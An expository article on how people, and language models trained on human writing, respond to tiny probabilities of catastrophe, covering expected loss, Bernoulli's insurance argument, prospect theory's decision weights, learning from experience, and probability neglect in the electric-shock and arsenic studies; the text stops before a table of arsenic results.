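# How people, and AI systems trained on human data, respond to tiny probabilities of catastrophe

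## Small probabilities, large losses and what a good response looks like

A low-probability, high-consequence risk is an event that is very unlikely in any one year but would do enormous harm if it happened. Examples include large asteroid impacts, reactor meltdowns, severe pandemics and, for a single household, a flood that comes once in several generations. Governments, insurers and families must decide how much to spend on protection against such events, usually without having lived through one. Economists and psychologists have long studied these decisions and find them inconsistent. People ignore some rare disasters, overpay to avoid others, and change their minds after one has just happened. More recently, researchers have put similar choices to language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. Calling any of these responses a mistake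 requires some account of a good response.

### Expected loss

Most accounts start from the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A hazard with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people has an expected loss of 100 deaths a year. A hazard ten times rarer and ten times deadlier has the same expected loss. Boslough (2019) gives that case for asteroids in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, where a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 100 million deaths adds 100 deaths a year to the total.

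The 100 is an average over a span far longer than recorded history, not a forecast. The toll is zero in nearly every year and enormous in a very few. In *Risk Analysis* (2010), a US National Research Council committee estimated that asteroids kill a long-run average of about 91 people a year worldwide, compared with three to seven for sharks, 36,000 for earthquakes and 1.2 million for traffic accidents. The shark and traffic figures are extrapolated from recorded deaths, but the asteroid figure comes from a model because there is no confirmed case of an asteroid killing anyone.

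Analysts estimate the expected number of deaths a year from asteroid impacts by multiplying the deaths that an impact of a given size would cause by the frequency of such impacts, then adding up the results across all sizes. Before astronomers searched systematically for asteroids more than a kilometre across, the estimate was more than 1,000. By the time they had found about 85 per cent of those asteroids, none of them on course to hit the Earth within a century, it had dropped to 91. The probability in an expected loss depends on what people know about a hazard, so a search can cut it by a factor of ten without any asteroid changing its path.

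People can also use an expected loss to set a budget. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, told a newspaper in 2015 that reducing asteroid risk was worth about $1 billion a year. According to Boslough, he roughly assumed that an impact every few million years would kill a billion people, that each life was worth several million dollars, and that recovery would cost ten years of world output. The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Rescue crews in the Mediterranean saved about 100,000 migrants in 2014 for some $120 million, or roughly $1,000 each, and the European Union still reduced the funding.

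### Why paying more than the expected loss can be reasonable

A person who cared only about expected loss would never buy insurance, because an insurer has to charge more than it expects to pay out. In a 1738 Latin paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained why sensible people buy it anyway. In his example, Caius, a St Petersburg merchant, has bought goods in Amsterdam that will fetch 10,000 rubles if they arrive. Five ships in a hundred sink on that route at that time of year, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800.

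Bernoulli's answer depends on how rich Caius is. He proposed that a small gain adds usefulness, or utility, in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, so a ducat matters twice as much to someone with half the fortune. Summing those small gains makes utility the logarithm of wealth. This curve flattens as wealth grows, so a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds. Economists call the resulting willingness to pay for certainty risk aversion. By this rule, Caius should insure at 800 rubles if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and go without if he has more. At 600 rubles, the threshold rises to 20,478. Offering the contract at 800 rubles makes sense only for an insurer who owns at least 14,243 rubles.

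Peters and Adamou (2015), in *Insurance makes wealth grow faster*, object that a utility function, such as the logarithm, describes people's choices without explaining them. They ask instead how fast wealth grows over time. Their example is a shipowner with $100,000 who each month stands to gain $4,000 from a voyage, with a 5 per cent chance of losing a $30,000 ship instead. Insurance that covers both the ship and the lost profit costs $1,800, which is $100 more than the expected loss. Averaged over many such owners, wealth grows 2.3 per cent a month without insurance and 2.2 per cent with it. But if one uninsured owner repeats the voyage every month, his wealth is multiplied by 1.04 in about nineteen months out of twenty and by 0.70 in the other, which compounds to just under 2 per cent a month. With insurance his wealth grows 2.2 per cent every month, so he ends up richer even though the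 insurance costs more than the expected loss.

The calculation is the same as Bernoulli's, since long-run compound growth is the average change in the logarithm of wealth. The new argument justifies using the logarithm, but only where wealth compounds and the person faces many risks in a row, so it is less useful for a choice that someone makes once.

Ruin is the extreme case. If the ship were everything the owner had, one wreck would leave him with nothing, and no later voyage could repair that. Bernoulli thought that anyone who stakes his whole fortune "acts like a simpleton", however large the prize. Practical insurance mathematics rests on the same concern. Since the early twentieth century, actuaries have worked to keep an insurer's chance of insolvency low, an approach called ruin theory.

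Some losses are also impossible to undo, and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that this alone can justify extra spending. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay now for an option to prevent it later. For example, diverting an asteroid takes years to decades of work, according to the National Research Council, so a government that waits until it is sure of a collision may be too late to prevent it. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) distinguishes this sense of irreversibility, which concerns the value of staying flexible, from another, the loss of something unique that no compensation replaces.

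Expected-loss calculations are even harder to apply to human extinction. Boslough observes that the human race is arguably worth more to itself than the sum of its members, and that one could call its value infinite. Any probability of extinction above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which would justify bankrupting the economy to prevent something that will almost certainly not happen for ages. Some philosophers respond by rounding down, or treating probabilities below some threshold as zero.

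A harder matter is whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss three problems that Sunstein devised, each with an expected loss of 200 lives:

- a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die;
- an even chance that 400 people die;
- the certain death of 200 people.

Sunstein would deal with the 200 million case before the others, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people. Rheinberger and Treich call a preference for the less concentrated risk catastrophe aversion, and their travel example suggests that it makes sense in some situations but not others. The US president and vice-president take separate planes. If each plane crashes with probability p, the chance that both die is p if they fly together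 and p² if they fly apart. Flying apart also raises the chance that at least one of them dies from p to nearly 2p. The expected number of deaths is 2p either way. A country that needs one of the two alive has good reason to separate them, but the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that a family of four has good reason to share a plane, because a crash would then leave almost nobody to grieve.

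When researchers ask people to make such choices on behalf of others, most accept the concentrated risk. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 fit this pattern and 3 suggest catastrophe aversion. The choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are weak evidence about disasters on Sunstein's scale. Still, they make it hard to call either attitude an error.

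### What would be an error

Risk aversion can justify a high price for safety, but it also constrains how that price should change with the probability of loss. In the earlier example, Caius has 5,043 rubles of other wealth, and 800 rubles is the most worth paying against a 5 per cent chance of shipwreck. If the chance falls to 5 in 10,000, Bernoulli's rule lowers his maximum to about 8 rubles. He is as risk averse as before and would still pay more than the expected loss of 5 rubles, but his maximum falls a hundredfold along with the probability. For any fixed view of how bad the loss would be, the most worth paying falls nearly in proportion to the probability, provided the probabilities are small. So dread of the loss, however strong, cannot justify paying about the same at both odds. Psychologists call one such habit probability neglect, in which people respond to how bad an outcome is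 but barely to how likely it is. A milder one, probability weighting, typically gives small stated chances too much influence.

A person who hears that engineers have lowered a risk from one in a million to one in 100 million may reasonably keep the same precautions if they doubt that anyone can estimate risks that precisely. The test is therefore reliable only when the person believes the numbers.

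The other clear error is changing an answer because the wording has changed. The best-known demonstration, which Rheinberger and Treich recount, is a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An unusual disease is expected to kill 600 people, and subjects choose between two programmes to fight it. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72 per cent chose the certain programme. In the other version, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do; 78 per cent chose the gamble. The programmes are identical in the two versions, so no attitude to risk can explain both majorities. Dozens of replications have found the same reversal. A one-third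 chance is far from tiny, though, so the experiment shows that wording affects choices but doesn't measure the effect for rare catastrophes.

Each of these tests compares two responses. A single answer, such as one high bid for insurance, seldom proves a mistake, because the bidder's wealth or fear of ruin might explain it.

### Known odds, unknown odds and arguments that may be wrong

The odds are known when everyone accepts the probabilities, as with a fair die or a lottery that publishes how many tickets it sold. They are unknown when nobody can put a defensible number on the event, such as a newly found virus starting to spread between people. Decision theorists call this ambiguity. Model error is the possibility that the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate is wrong. A safety study may estimate a risk of one in a billion and still contain a mistake in its physics.

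Boslough offers a thought experiment in which known odds become doubtful. An experimenter aims three six-chamber revolvers, one with six rounds at a volunteer's expensive phone, one with three rounds at the volunteer's foot, and one with a single round at the volunteer's head. The volunteer may remove one round and must then fire one gun. By the stated odds, the best choice is to remove the single round from the third gun and fire that one, at a calculated risk of zero. Many people would rather shoot the phone, and Boslough thinks that choice can be reasonable. The volunteer may not have seen the round come out, or may misunderstand how revolvers work, and people do get shot with guns that everyone believed to be empty. There is some chance that the calculation has left something out, and the error could kill the volunteer.

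Estimates of real hazards have the same weakness, though it is less dramatic. In 1908 an object from space exploded over the Tunguska river in Siberia and flattened at least 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Scientists who put the energy at 10 to 20 megatons of TNT expect an event like it about once in 2,000 years. In later simulations cited by the National Research Council, which include the blast's downward momentum, 3 to 5 megatons do the same damage. Smaller asteroids are more common, so the estimated interval shrinks to a few hundred years. The change in the model alone made the estimated frequency several times higher.

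### How a language model acquires habits of choice

Several stages of training shape a language model's choices. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, which contains people's fears and misjudgements about risk as well as textbooks on probability. They then have people compare alternative answers and train the model to give the kind people prefer. The result is a conversational model, which follows instructions and chats. To make a reasoning model, developers add training on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics, and reward the model when its step-by-step working ends in the right result. The first two stages draw on what people write and like, so the model can pick up human habits of choice there, while the added training rewards correct calculation. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026)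 studied risky choices by 20 models. Their paired comparisons of openly available models suggest that mathematical training is a key factor in why reasoning models choose differently from conversational ones.

Ten cases, from laboratory gambles and flood insurance to collider safety reports and experiments on language models, bear on whether responses to a very unlikely catastrophe depend on its probability and size or on something else, such as fear, phrasing or the memory of a recent disaster. They also bear on which of these habits an AI trained on human data would pick up.

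## Gambles with stated odds, and the same odds learned from experience

In most laboratory research on risk, researchers tell people the odds of each outcome and ask them to choose. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, put questions of this kind to students and university teachers in Israel. One question offered a choice between a sure loss of 5 Israeli pounds and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. The expected loss is 5 pounds either way, but 83 per cent of the 72 respondents took the sure loss.

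The majority's choice fits Bernoulli's rule, since the median family took home about 3,000 pounds a month and losing 5,000 would have hurt. But Kahneman and Tversky also offered a choice between a sure gain of 5 pounds and a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000, and 72 per cent of respondents chose the gamble. Someone following Bernoulli's rule would take the sure 5 pounds, because gaining 5,000 adds less than a thousand times as much utility as gaining 5.

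### Prospect theory and decision weights

Kahneman and Tversky explained both answers with prospect theory, which changes Bernoulli's account in two ways. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from where they stand now, not by their total wealth. They also multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, w(p), instead of its probability p. Researchers infer decision weights from people's choices, and the weights measure how much a probability influences those choices, not how likely people believe the outcome to be. A person can be sure that a coin lands heads half the time and still choose as though a 50 per cent chance of winning counted for less than half.

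In prospect theory, each extra pound lost matters less than the one before, so the step from losing 100 to losing 200 seems bigger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. Losing 5,000 pounds is therefore less than a thousand times as bad as losing 5, which on its own would push people towards the gamble. If they take the sure loss anyway, the weight they give to the one-in-a-thousand chance, w(0.001), must be larger than the value of losing 5 divided by the value of losing 5,000. That ratio is above 0.001, so they are giving the small probability too much weight. With the curve that the two psychologists later estimated for losses, the ratio is about 0.0023, so the chance must carry more than twice its proper weight.

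The assumption that value flattens as losses grow may not hold here. Kahneman and Tversky themselves allow that a loss can hurt sharply more once it would force someone to sell their house and move to a worse neighbourhood. If 5,000 pounds was a loss of that kind for the respondents, they could have paid to avoid the risk without distorting its probability.

A different pair of questions avoids this problem. When 66 people chose between a 90 per cent chance of losing 3,000 pounds and a 45 per cent chance of losing 6,000, 92 per cent chose the gamble with the larger loss. When the chances were 0.002 and 0.001 instead, 70 per cent chose the gamble with the smaller loss. The smaller loss is exactly twice as likely as the larger one in both questions, so anyone who weighted outcomes by their probabilities would give the same answer to both, however much they dreaded losing 6,000. The change in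 the majority implies that halving a chance from 0.002 to 0.001 removes less than half of its weight in people's decisions.

Kahneman and Tversky found a related habit when they asked 95 Stanford students to imagine that full insurance cover was barely worth its price, then offered them a different policy at half the premium. If a loss occurred, there was an even chance that the customer would pay the other half and receive full compensation, and an even chance that the company would refund the premium and pay nothing. Expected-utility theory implies that anyone indifferent to full cover should want the cheaper policy, but 80 per cent declined it. They valued halving the risk less than eliminating the remaining half. Kahneman and Tversky note that much real protection, such as burglar alarms and new tyres, also only reduces a risk.

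The respondents did not win or lose any money. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that this was a difficulty but argued that people often know how they would act in a real situation. They also reported almost the same results from groups in Stockholm and Michigan.

### The weighting function

Thirteen years later, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured decision weights in more detail. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, none with special training in decision theory, for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 5 per cent chance of losing $100, beside a list of seven sure amounts, and the student said which amounts were preferable to the gamble. A second, narrower list then located the amount at which the student switched. Each student priced 56 gambles in this way, half of them gains and half losses.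 To describe the results, the two psychologists fitted a curve with one parameter, γ (gamma):

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The further γ falls below 1, the more the curve overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. The median fitted γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

Take a 1 per cent chance of a loss. Raising 0.01 to the power 0.69 gives 0.0417, and raising 0.99 to the same power gives 0.993. Their sum, 1.035, raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.051. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.051 gives a weight of about 0.040, four times the probability. The same steps with 0.61 give 0.055 for a gain. Other probabilities come out like this:

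| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

*Rediscovering Risk* (Johnson, 2004), a review of the field for marketing researchers, reports that in most estimates people give too much weight to probabilities below a point somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4, and too little to those above it.

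The median student valued a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 at a sure loss of $8, against an expected loss of $5. This is the same ratio as the 800 rubles that Caius's insurer wanted for an expected loss of 500. But 800 rubles made sense for Caius only because the cargo was worth about twice the rest of his fortune. By the same rule of Bernoulli's, the student's $8 would make sense only if losing the $100 left the student with no more than about $50. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain such a high price for such a small stake, but decision weights can.

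The students received a flat $25 each. Tversky and Kahneman defended this by citing an experiment in Beijing by the economists Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, in which master's students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, these students still priced a 5 per cent chance of winning at three times its expected value, so high stakes did not remove the overweighting, at least for gains. The same experiment with losses would be far harder to run, since few people would agree to risk three months' income.

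### Why the curve says little about one in a million

At p = 0.000001, the formula gives a loss a weight of about 0.000072, or 72 times its probability, and a gain a weight of about 219 times its probability. The multiple grows as the probability shrinks. When p is very small, the formula is roughly p^γ, so each tenfold drop in the chance of a loss cuts its weight only about fivefold. For a loss with a one-in-a-billion chance, the weight is about 600 times the probability. By this formula, people would worry about a large asteroid some 70 times more than its probability warrants.

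The experiment doesn't support that figure, because the lowest probability that Tversky and Kahneman tested was 1 per cent, ten thousand times higher than one in a million. They claimed a reasonably good fit only between 5 and 95 per cent, and the answers at 1 per cent suggest why they were cautious. The median student considered a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 as bad as losing $3 for certain, which is one and a half times the expected loss, and a 1 per cent chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14, which is three and a half times. The fitted curves for weights and values together predict about $5 and $10, too high for the first gamble and too low for the second.

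The result at one in a million also depends on which formula the researcher picks. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another popular curve, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α). With α set at 0.65, it stays within about 0.02 of the fitted curve for losses from 5 to 95 per cent, and researchers could hardly distinguish the two with data from 25 people. At one in a million, Prelec's curve gives a weight of 0.004, which is 4,000 times the probability, compared with 72 times for the fitted curve. Choices between gambles at ordinary odds cannot show which weight is more accurate, or whether either is accurate.

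People's responses to such odds may also not follow a smooth curve. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people have a limited ability to grasp extreme probabilities, so "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted". They suggested that people may drop a very unlikely outcome when they simplify a choice before making it. If people keep the outcome, the least weight they can give it may be far more than a one-in-a-million chance deserves. The curve Kahneman and Tversky drew therefore stops short of probabilities of zero and one. They repeated the warning in 1992, and Johnson gives the same warning about probabilities near zero and one.

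An average can hide a split between people who ignore a tiny risk and people who overweight it. Suppose nine people in ten ignore a one-in-a-million risk and the tenth treats it as one in a thousand. The average weight is then 100 times the probability, but nobody's own weight is close to that. A government that planned around the average would misjudge all ten. In laboratory insurance experiments, many people bid nothing and others bid far too much.

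People differed even at the moderate odds of the 1992 experiment. For losses with a probability of 10 per cent or less, 22 of the 25 students mostly preferred the sure loss, and the other three mostly preferred to gamble. Johnson cites later estimates for individuals in which some people also gave small probabilities too little weight.

### When nobody states the odds

Outside the laboratory people seldom get a reliable figure, so they first have to judge how likely the event is. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished this judgment from the weight a probability gets in a decision. Someone who thinks plane crashes happen ten times as often as they do is overestimating, while someone who knows the correct figure but gives it too much weight is overweighting. The two errors can add up. Johnson describes a survey in which people would pay an average of $14.12 for life insurance covering terrorism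 on a flight to London, but only $12.13 for the same sum covering death from any cause. The second policy includes the first, so its price should be at least as high. Johnson attributes the result to terrorism coming to mind more easily than a general list of causes, because people judge things that come to mind easily to be more likely.

People can also learn the odds by watching what happens, and in experiments this reverses the usual result. Psychologists use the term "description–experience gap" for the difference between choices made from stated odds and choices made after sampling outcomes. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev, 2004) established the gap by comparing two groups. One group read the probabilities, as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents had. The other group saw two unlabelled buttons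 on a screen. Each press showed an outcome from that button's gamble at no cost, and participants could press as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

One problem offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Nearly two-thirds of the people who read the odds took the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts. Fewer than a third of those who sampled outcomes from the same gamble did so, choosing as if the rare loss hardly mattered.

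Small samples explain much of the gap. The typical participant pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times for each button. An event with a 10 per cent chance on each draw has a 48 per cent chance of not appearing in seven draws, and a person who has never seen the large loss has no reason to give anything up to avoid it.

The problem gets worse as events become rarer. If people draw 20 times from a gamble, about 82 per cent of them (0.99^20) will never see an outcome that has a 1 per cent probability, and may conclude that the risk doesn't exist. The other 18 per cent will see it at least once and may conclude that it happens at least 5 per cent of the time. The observed frequency averages 1 per cent across everybody, but no individual can observe 1 per cent in 20 draws. A person needs 299 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a 1 per cent event at least once,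 and about 3 million draws for a one-in-a-million event.

Sampling error is the difference between an outcome's frequency in a sample and its true probability. Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 participants to find out how much of the gap it explains. They concluded that reliance on small samples was the largest single cause, because people who could stop sampling when they liked did so before they had seen every possible outcome. The gap persisted when sampling error was close to zero, so it must have other causes too. Its size also depended on the structure of the problem, and they found signs that people weight probabilities differently after experience when one option is risky and the other safe. Most decisions about protection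 have this structure, since people choose between paying a sure premium and risking a rare loss.

A more recent experiment clearly shows the part of the effect that sampling error doesn't explain. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, recruited 110 people online as a comparison group for language models. Each person chose between the same two options 100 times and saw what both had paid after every choice. In one task, the first option always paid 0. The second paid 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points a round. People chose the second option 71 per cent of the time.

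Participants almost certainly saw the loss, which came up about ten times on average over 100 rounds. The chance that it never came up is about 1 in 38,000. A taste for gambling doesn't explain the result either, because another group faced the mirror image, an option that lost 1 point nine times in ten and won 10 points the tenth time. People chose it only 28 per cent of the time, although it was slightly favourable on average. In both tasks they chose as if the rare event counted for less than its probability, whereas random clicking would have put both figures near 50 per cent. But the stakes were tiny. Points raised the chance of a £0.50 bonus, and the average penalty for the wrong choice was a tenth of a point a round. The result is therefore firm evidence that people gave the rare event too little weight in these tasks, but poor evidence about how they treat a loss they could not afford.

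The effect of a loss on later choices also changed from round to round. People switched away from the risky option 33 per cent of the time just after the 10-point loss, compared with 22 per cent just after winning a point. Yet the risky option was most popular three rounds after a loss. People then became more cautious again, as if a loss became more likely the longer they went without one. The same pattern appears in earlier experiments, where this renewed caution peaks some 12 to 15 rounds after the rare event.

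Johnson summarises an experiment by Elke Weber, Sharoni Shafir and Ann-Renée Blais that found the same reversal with cards drawn from a deck, and adds that consumers mostly learn about risks from experience, since few ever read a probability. People learn about many natural hazards this way too. If a hazard has a 1 per cent chance of striking each year, a person who has lived with it for 30 years has a 74 per cent chance of never having seen it. That person may pay too little attention to a risk that would seem alarming as a printed figure.

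### Risk or complexity

Prospect theory describes a distorted response to probability. Some economists now suspect that the distortion arises because gambles are hard to value and has little to do with probability itself. Enke and Graeber, in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, use the term cognitive uncertainty for a person's doubt about which decision is best given their own preferences. Part of that doubt can come from not knowing how to combine, say, a 10 per cent chance and a $25 prize into one figure. A doubtful person who settles for a middling price will pay too much for a 10 per cent chance and too little for a 90 per cent chance. This matches the shape of prospect theory's weighting function without requiring any attitude to risk.

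In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea used a test that separates the two explanations. He showed people sets of 100 boxes with money inside. For example, 10 boxes might hold $25 each and the other 90 nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opens one box at random and pays what is in it, so the set is a 10 per cent chance of $25. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, the computer opens every box, adds up the money and divides by 100, so the same set pays $2.50 for certain. The pictures and the arithmetic are the same in both, but the mirror involves no risk, so valuing it at anything other than $2.50 is a mistake.

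The 184 people in the main experiment made that mistake in the pattern prospect theory describes. They overvalued mirrors built on 10 and 25 per cent, undervalued those built on 75 and 90 per cent, and did the reverse with losses. The pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and people who showed it strongly in one also tended to show it strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). If the pattern came from feelings about risk, everyone should have shown it in lotteries alone, but only 14 per cent did.

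Oprea also tried to eliminate the errors. Simplifying the arithmetic by using 4 boxes instead of 100 had little effect. University students with more training and five times the stakes showed a weaker pattern, but it persisted in both versions. Changing how people stated their prices altered the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prices reveal a settled preference.

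If Oprea is right, overweighting a small chance is a mistake about value that people would want to correct, so an adviser need not respect it as a taste. He concludes that policy should not accommodate such habits as if they were real preferences.

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, replied that Oprea's experiment had simply confused people. Before the main task, participants answered multiple-choice questions about how the lotteries and mirrors paid, and 75 per cent got at least one wrong. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors at exactly what they paid and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn also reports on the blog Data Colada that about 21 per cent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as pricing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of it, compared with about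 3 per cent in earlier studies.

Confusion can look like the effect under study. If someone who has stopped paying attention picks a price at random between nothing and $25, the average pick is $12.50, which is far too much for a 10 per cent chance of $25 and far too little for a 90 per cent chance. Careless answers therefore look like overweighting of small probabilities and underweighting of large ones. They also produce Oprea's correlation, since a person who is careless about lotteries is probably careless about mirrors too.

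Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach, and that people made far fewer errors by the end. He also objects to using the median. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the average valuation of mirrors still departs from the true value in the direction of prospect theory, and significantly so for every gamble that tests the pattern. About 75 per cent of the errors in valuing mirrors run in that direction, the same share as for lotteries, and the correlation also remains.

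These replies answer the claim that nobody understood the mirrors, but they are weaker against the claim that people answered carelessly. A few people guessing can shift the average without moving the median. The 75 per cent figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. If people guessed evenly along a scale from nothing to $25, between 75 and 90 per cent of their errors would fall on the side that prospect theory predicts, because that side has more room. Some evidence still favours Oprea, since even people who understood the payments sometimes misvalued a sure sum, and the same people tended to misprice lotteries.

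The two sides ended the exchange closer than their titles suggest. Simonsohn says both agree that careless answers can look like probability weighting and that past researchers paid too little attention to this danger. They still disagree about how much of the older evidence it undermines. Direct choices between two options are a better test than prices, because random answers push choices towards an even split and so cannot create a large majority, but reports of the results conflict. According to Oprea, a follow-up by the economist Ferdinand Vieider found that people choose between mirrors almost exactly as they choose between lotteries. According to Simonsohn, a later experiment by George Wu, one of the four critics, found large differences. Wu's participants took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the gains were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. Even so,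 only half of them chose the 10 per cent lottery, where prospect theory would predict a majority.

Neither side tested a probability below 10 per cent, so the dispute bears only indirectly on rare disasters. The 1979 question about a one-in-a-thousand loss was a direct choice, and guessing would not have produced an 83 per cent majority. That majority could still reflect a rule of thumb that people use because the gamble is hard to value. A riskless version of the question would offer a choice between losing 5 pounds and losing one-thousandth of 5,000 pounds. If most people preferred to lose the plain 5 pounds there too, Oprea's explanation would extend to much longer odds than those he tested.

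## Electric shocks and arsenic: ignoring probability when the outcome is feared

In the gambles described so far the stakes were money, and even people who gave small chances too much weight paid a good deal more to avoid a likely loss than an unlikely one. Catastrophes also bring pain, illness and death. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that probability matters less when an outcome arouses strong feelings. They asked people to imagine an experiment that might give them a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock" and to name the most they would pay to get out of it. Other people imagined an experiment that might cost them a $20 penalty. Each participant learned of only one chance of the bad outcome, which was 1 per cent, 99 per cent or certainty. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, the essay that gave the habit its name, reports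 these median prices:

| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance | Ratio of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

The nearly certain shock was 99 times as likely as the unlikely one, so someone who would pay $10 to avoid the nearly certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid the unlikely one. The median offer for avoiding the unlikely shock was about $7, or 70 times as much.

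The cash prices also rose by much less than 99 times, but ordinary probability weighting can explain that. The curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 gives a 99 per cent chance of a loss about 24 times the weight of a 1 per cent chance, not far from the 18-fold rise in the cash prices. The curve is unreliable so close to certainty, but that ratio of weights would have to be wrong by a factor of more than fifteen to explain the shock prices.

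Sunstein distinguishes probability neglect from overestimating an event's probability when examples come easily to mind, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The people who would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than against every cause of death may have overestimated the probability of terrorism, or they may have pictured an attack without considering its likelihood. In the shock experiment, misjudged odds are a less likely explanation because the researchers told participants the odds.

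### Risk as feelings

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, proposed that people respond to a risk in two ways at once. They judge it, mainly by how likely and how bad the outcomes are. They also have an immediate feeling about it, such as fear or dread, which depends on other things, including how vividly they can picture the outcome and how soon it may come. When the two conflict, the feeling often determines what people do. Earlier theories of choice mostly left this feeling out, though some included emotions that people expect to have later, such as regret, as one more consequence to weigh.

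According to this account, the feeling barely responds to probability because it comes from a mental picture. People who imagine winning a lottery picture much the same scene whether their chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. They picture very different scenes for a $10,000 prize and a $10 million prize. If dread works the same way, most of the worry arrives when a risk rises from zero to a small chance, and further increases add little. This would explain why people value eliminating a risk so highly. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which people would pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from an insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second cut prevents twice as many poisonings.

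The best evidence that fear is insensitive to probability comes from experiments with real electric shocks. Around 1970, several groups of researchers told volunteers the probability that a countdown would end in a painful shock, then measured their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, as they waited. Volunteers who expected a stronger shock showed more arousal, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero.

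In another study, Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee asked people to price risky investments and to rate how worried they would be while waiting for the outcome. Prices responded to probability much more than worry ratings did. But the statistical test for prices only just passed the usual threshold, so the evidence that prices and worry respond differently to probability is weak.

The other half of the theory is that feelings drive choices. Loewenstein and colleagues base this partly on a card game in which the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues tested patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex. Players drew from four decks. Two paid more per card but contained occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose overall. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a risky deck. The patients had no such reaction, returned to the risky decks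 sooner after a loss, and often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win.

The patients lost partly because of how the researchers designed the decks. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that if the decks with large losses had been better on average, fear would have cost the healthy players money. They also concede that the brain damage may have affected more than fear.

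Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants were paying to avoid the whole experiment, including the wait for a possible shock. If that wait is unpleasant, their prices may be less foolish than they look. Suppose someone finds the wait as bad as losing $6.97, whatever the odds, and the shock as bad as losing $3.06. That person would pay $7 to escape a 1 per cent chance of a shock and $10 to escape a 99 per cent chance, which are the two median prices. Sunstein makes a similar point about people who accept that a plane crash is very unlikely but refuse to fly because they don't want to spend the journey afraid. Their choice can be consistent, but the price they would pay to avoid flying reflects their fear more than the danger.

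### Arsenic in drinking water

An electric shock and a $20 penalty differ in more than the feelings they arouse. Sunstein tried to change the feelings alone. He asked 83 University of Chicago law students for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water, basing the questions on real choices facing the US Environmental Protection Agency. The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for some students and 1 in 100,000 for others. About half of each group read a plain description of the risk, and the rest also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Each student saw one version and ticked one of seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more".

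Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report a repeat of the experiment with 67 students at Harvard Law School in 2008. The average prices at the two schools were:

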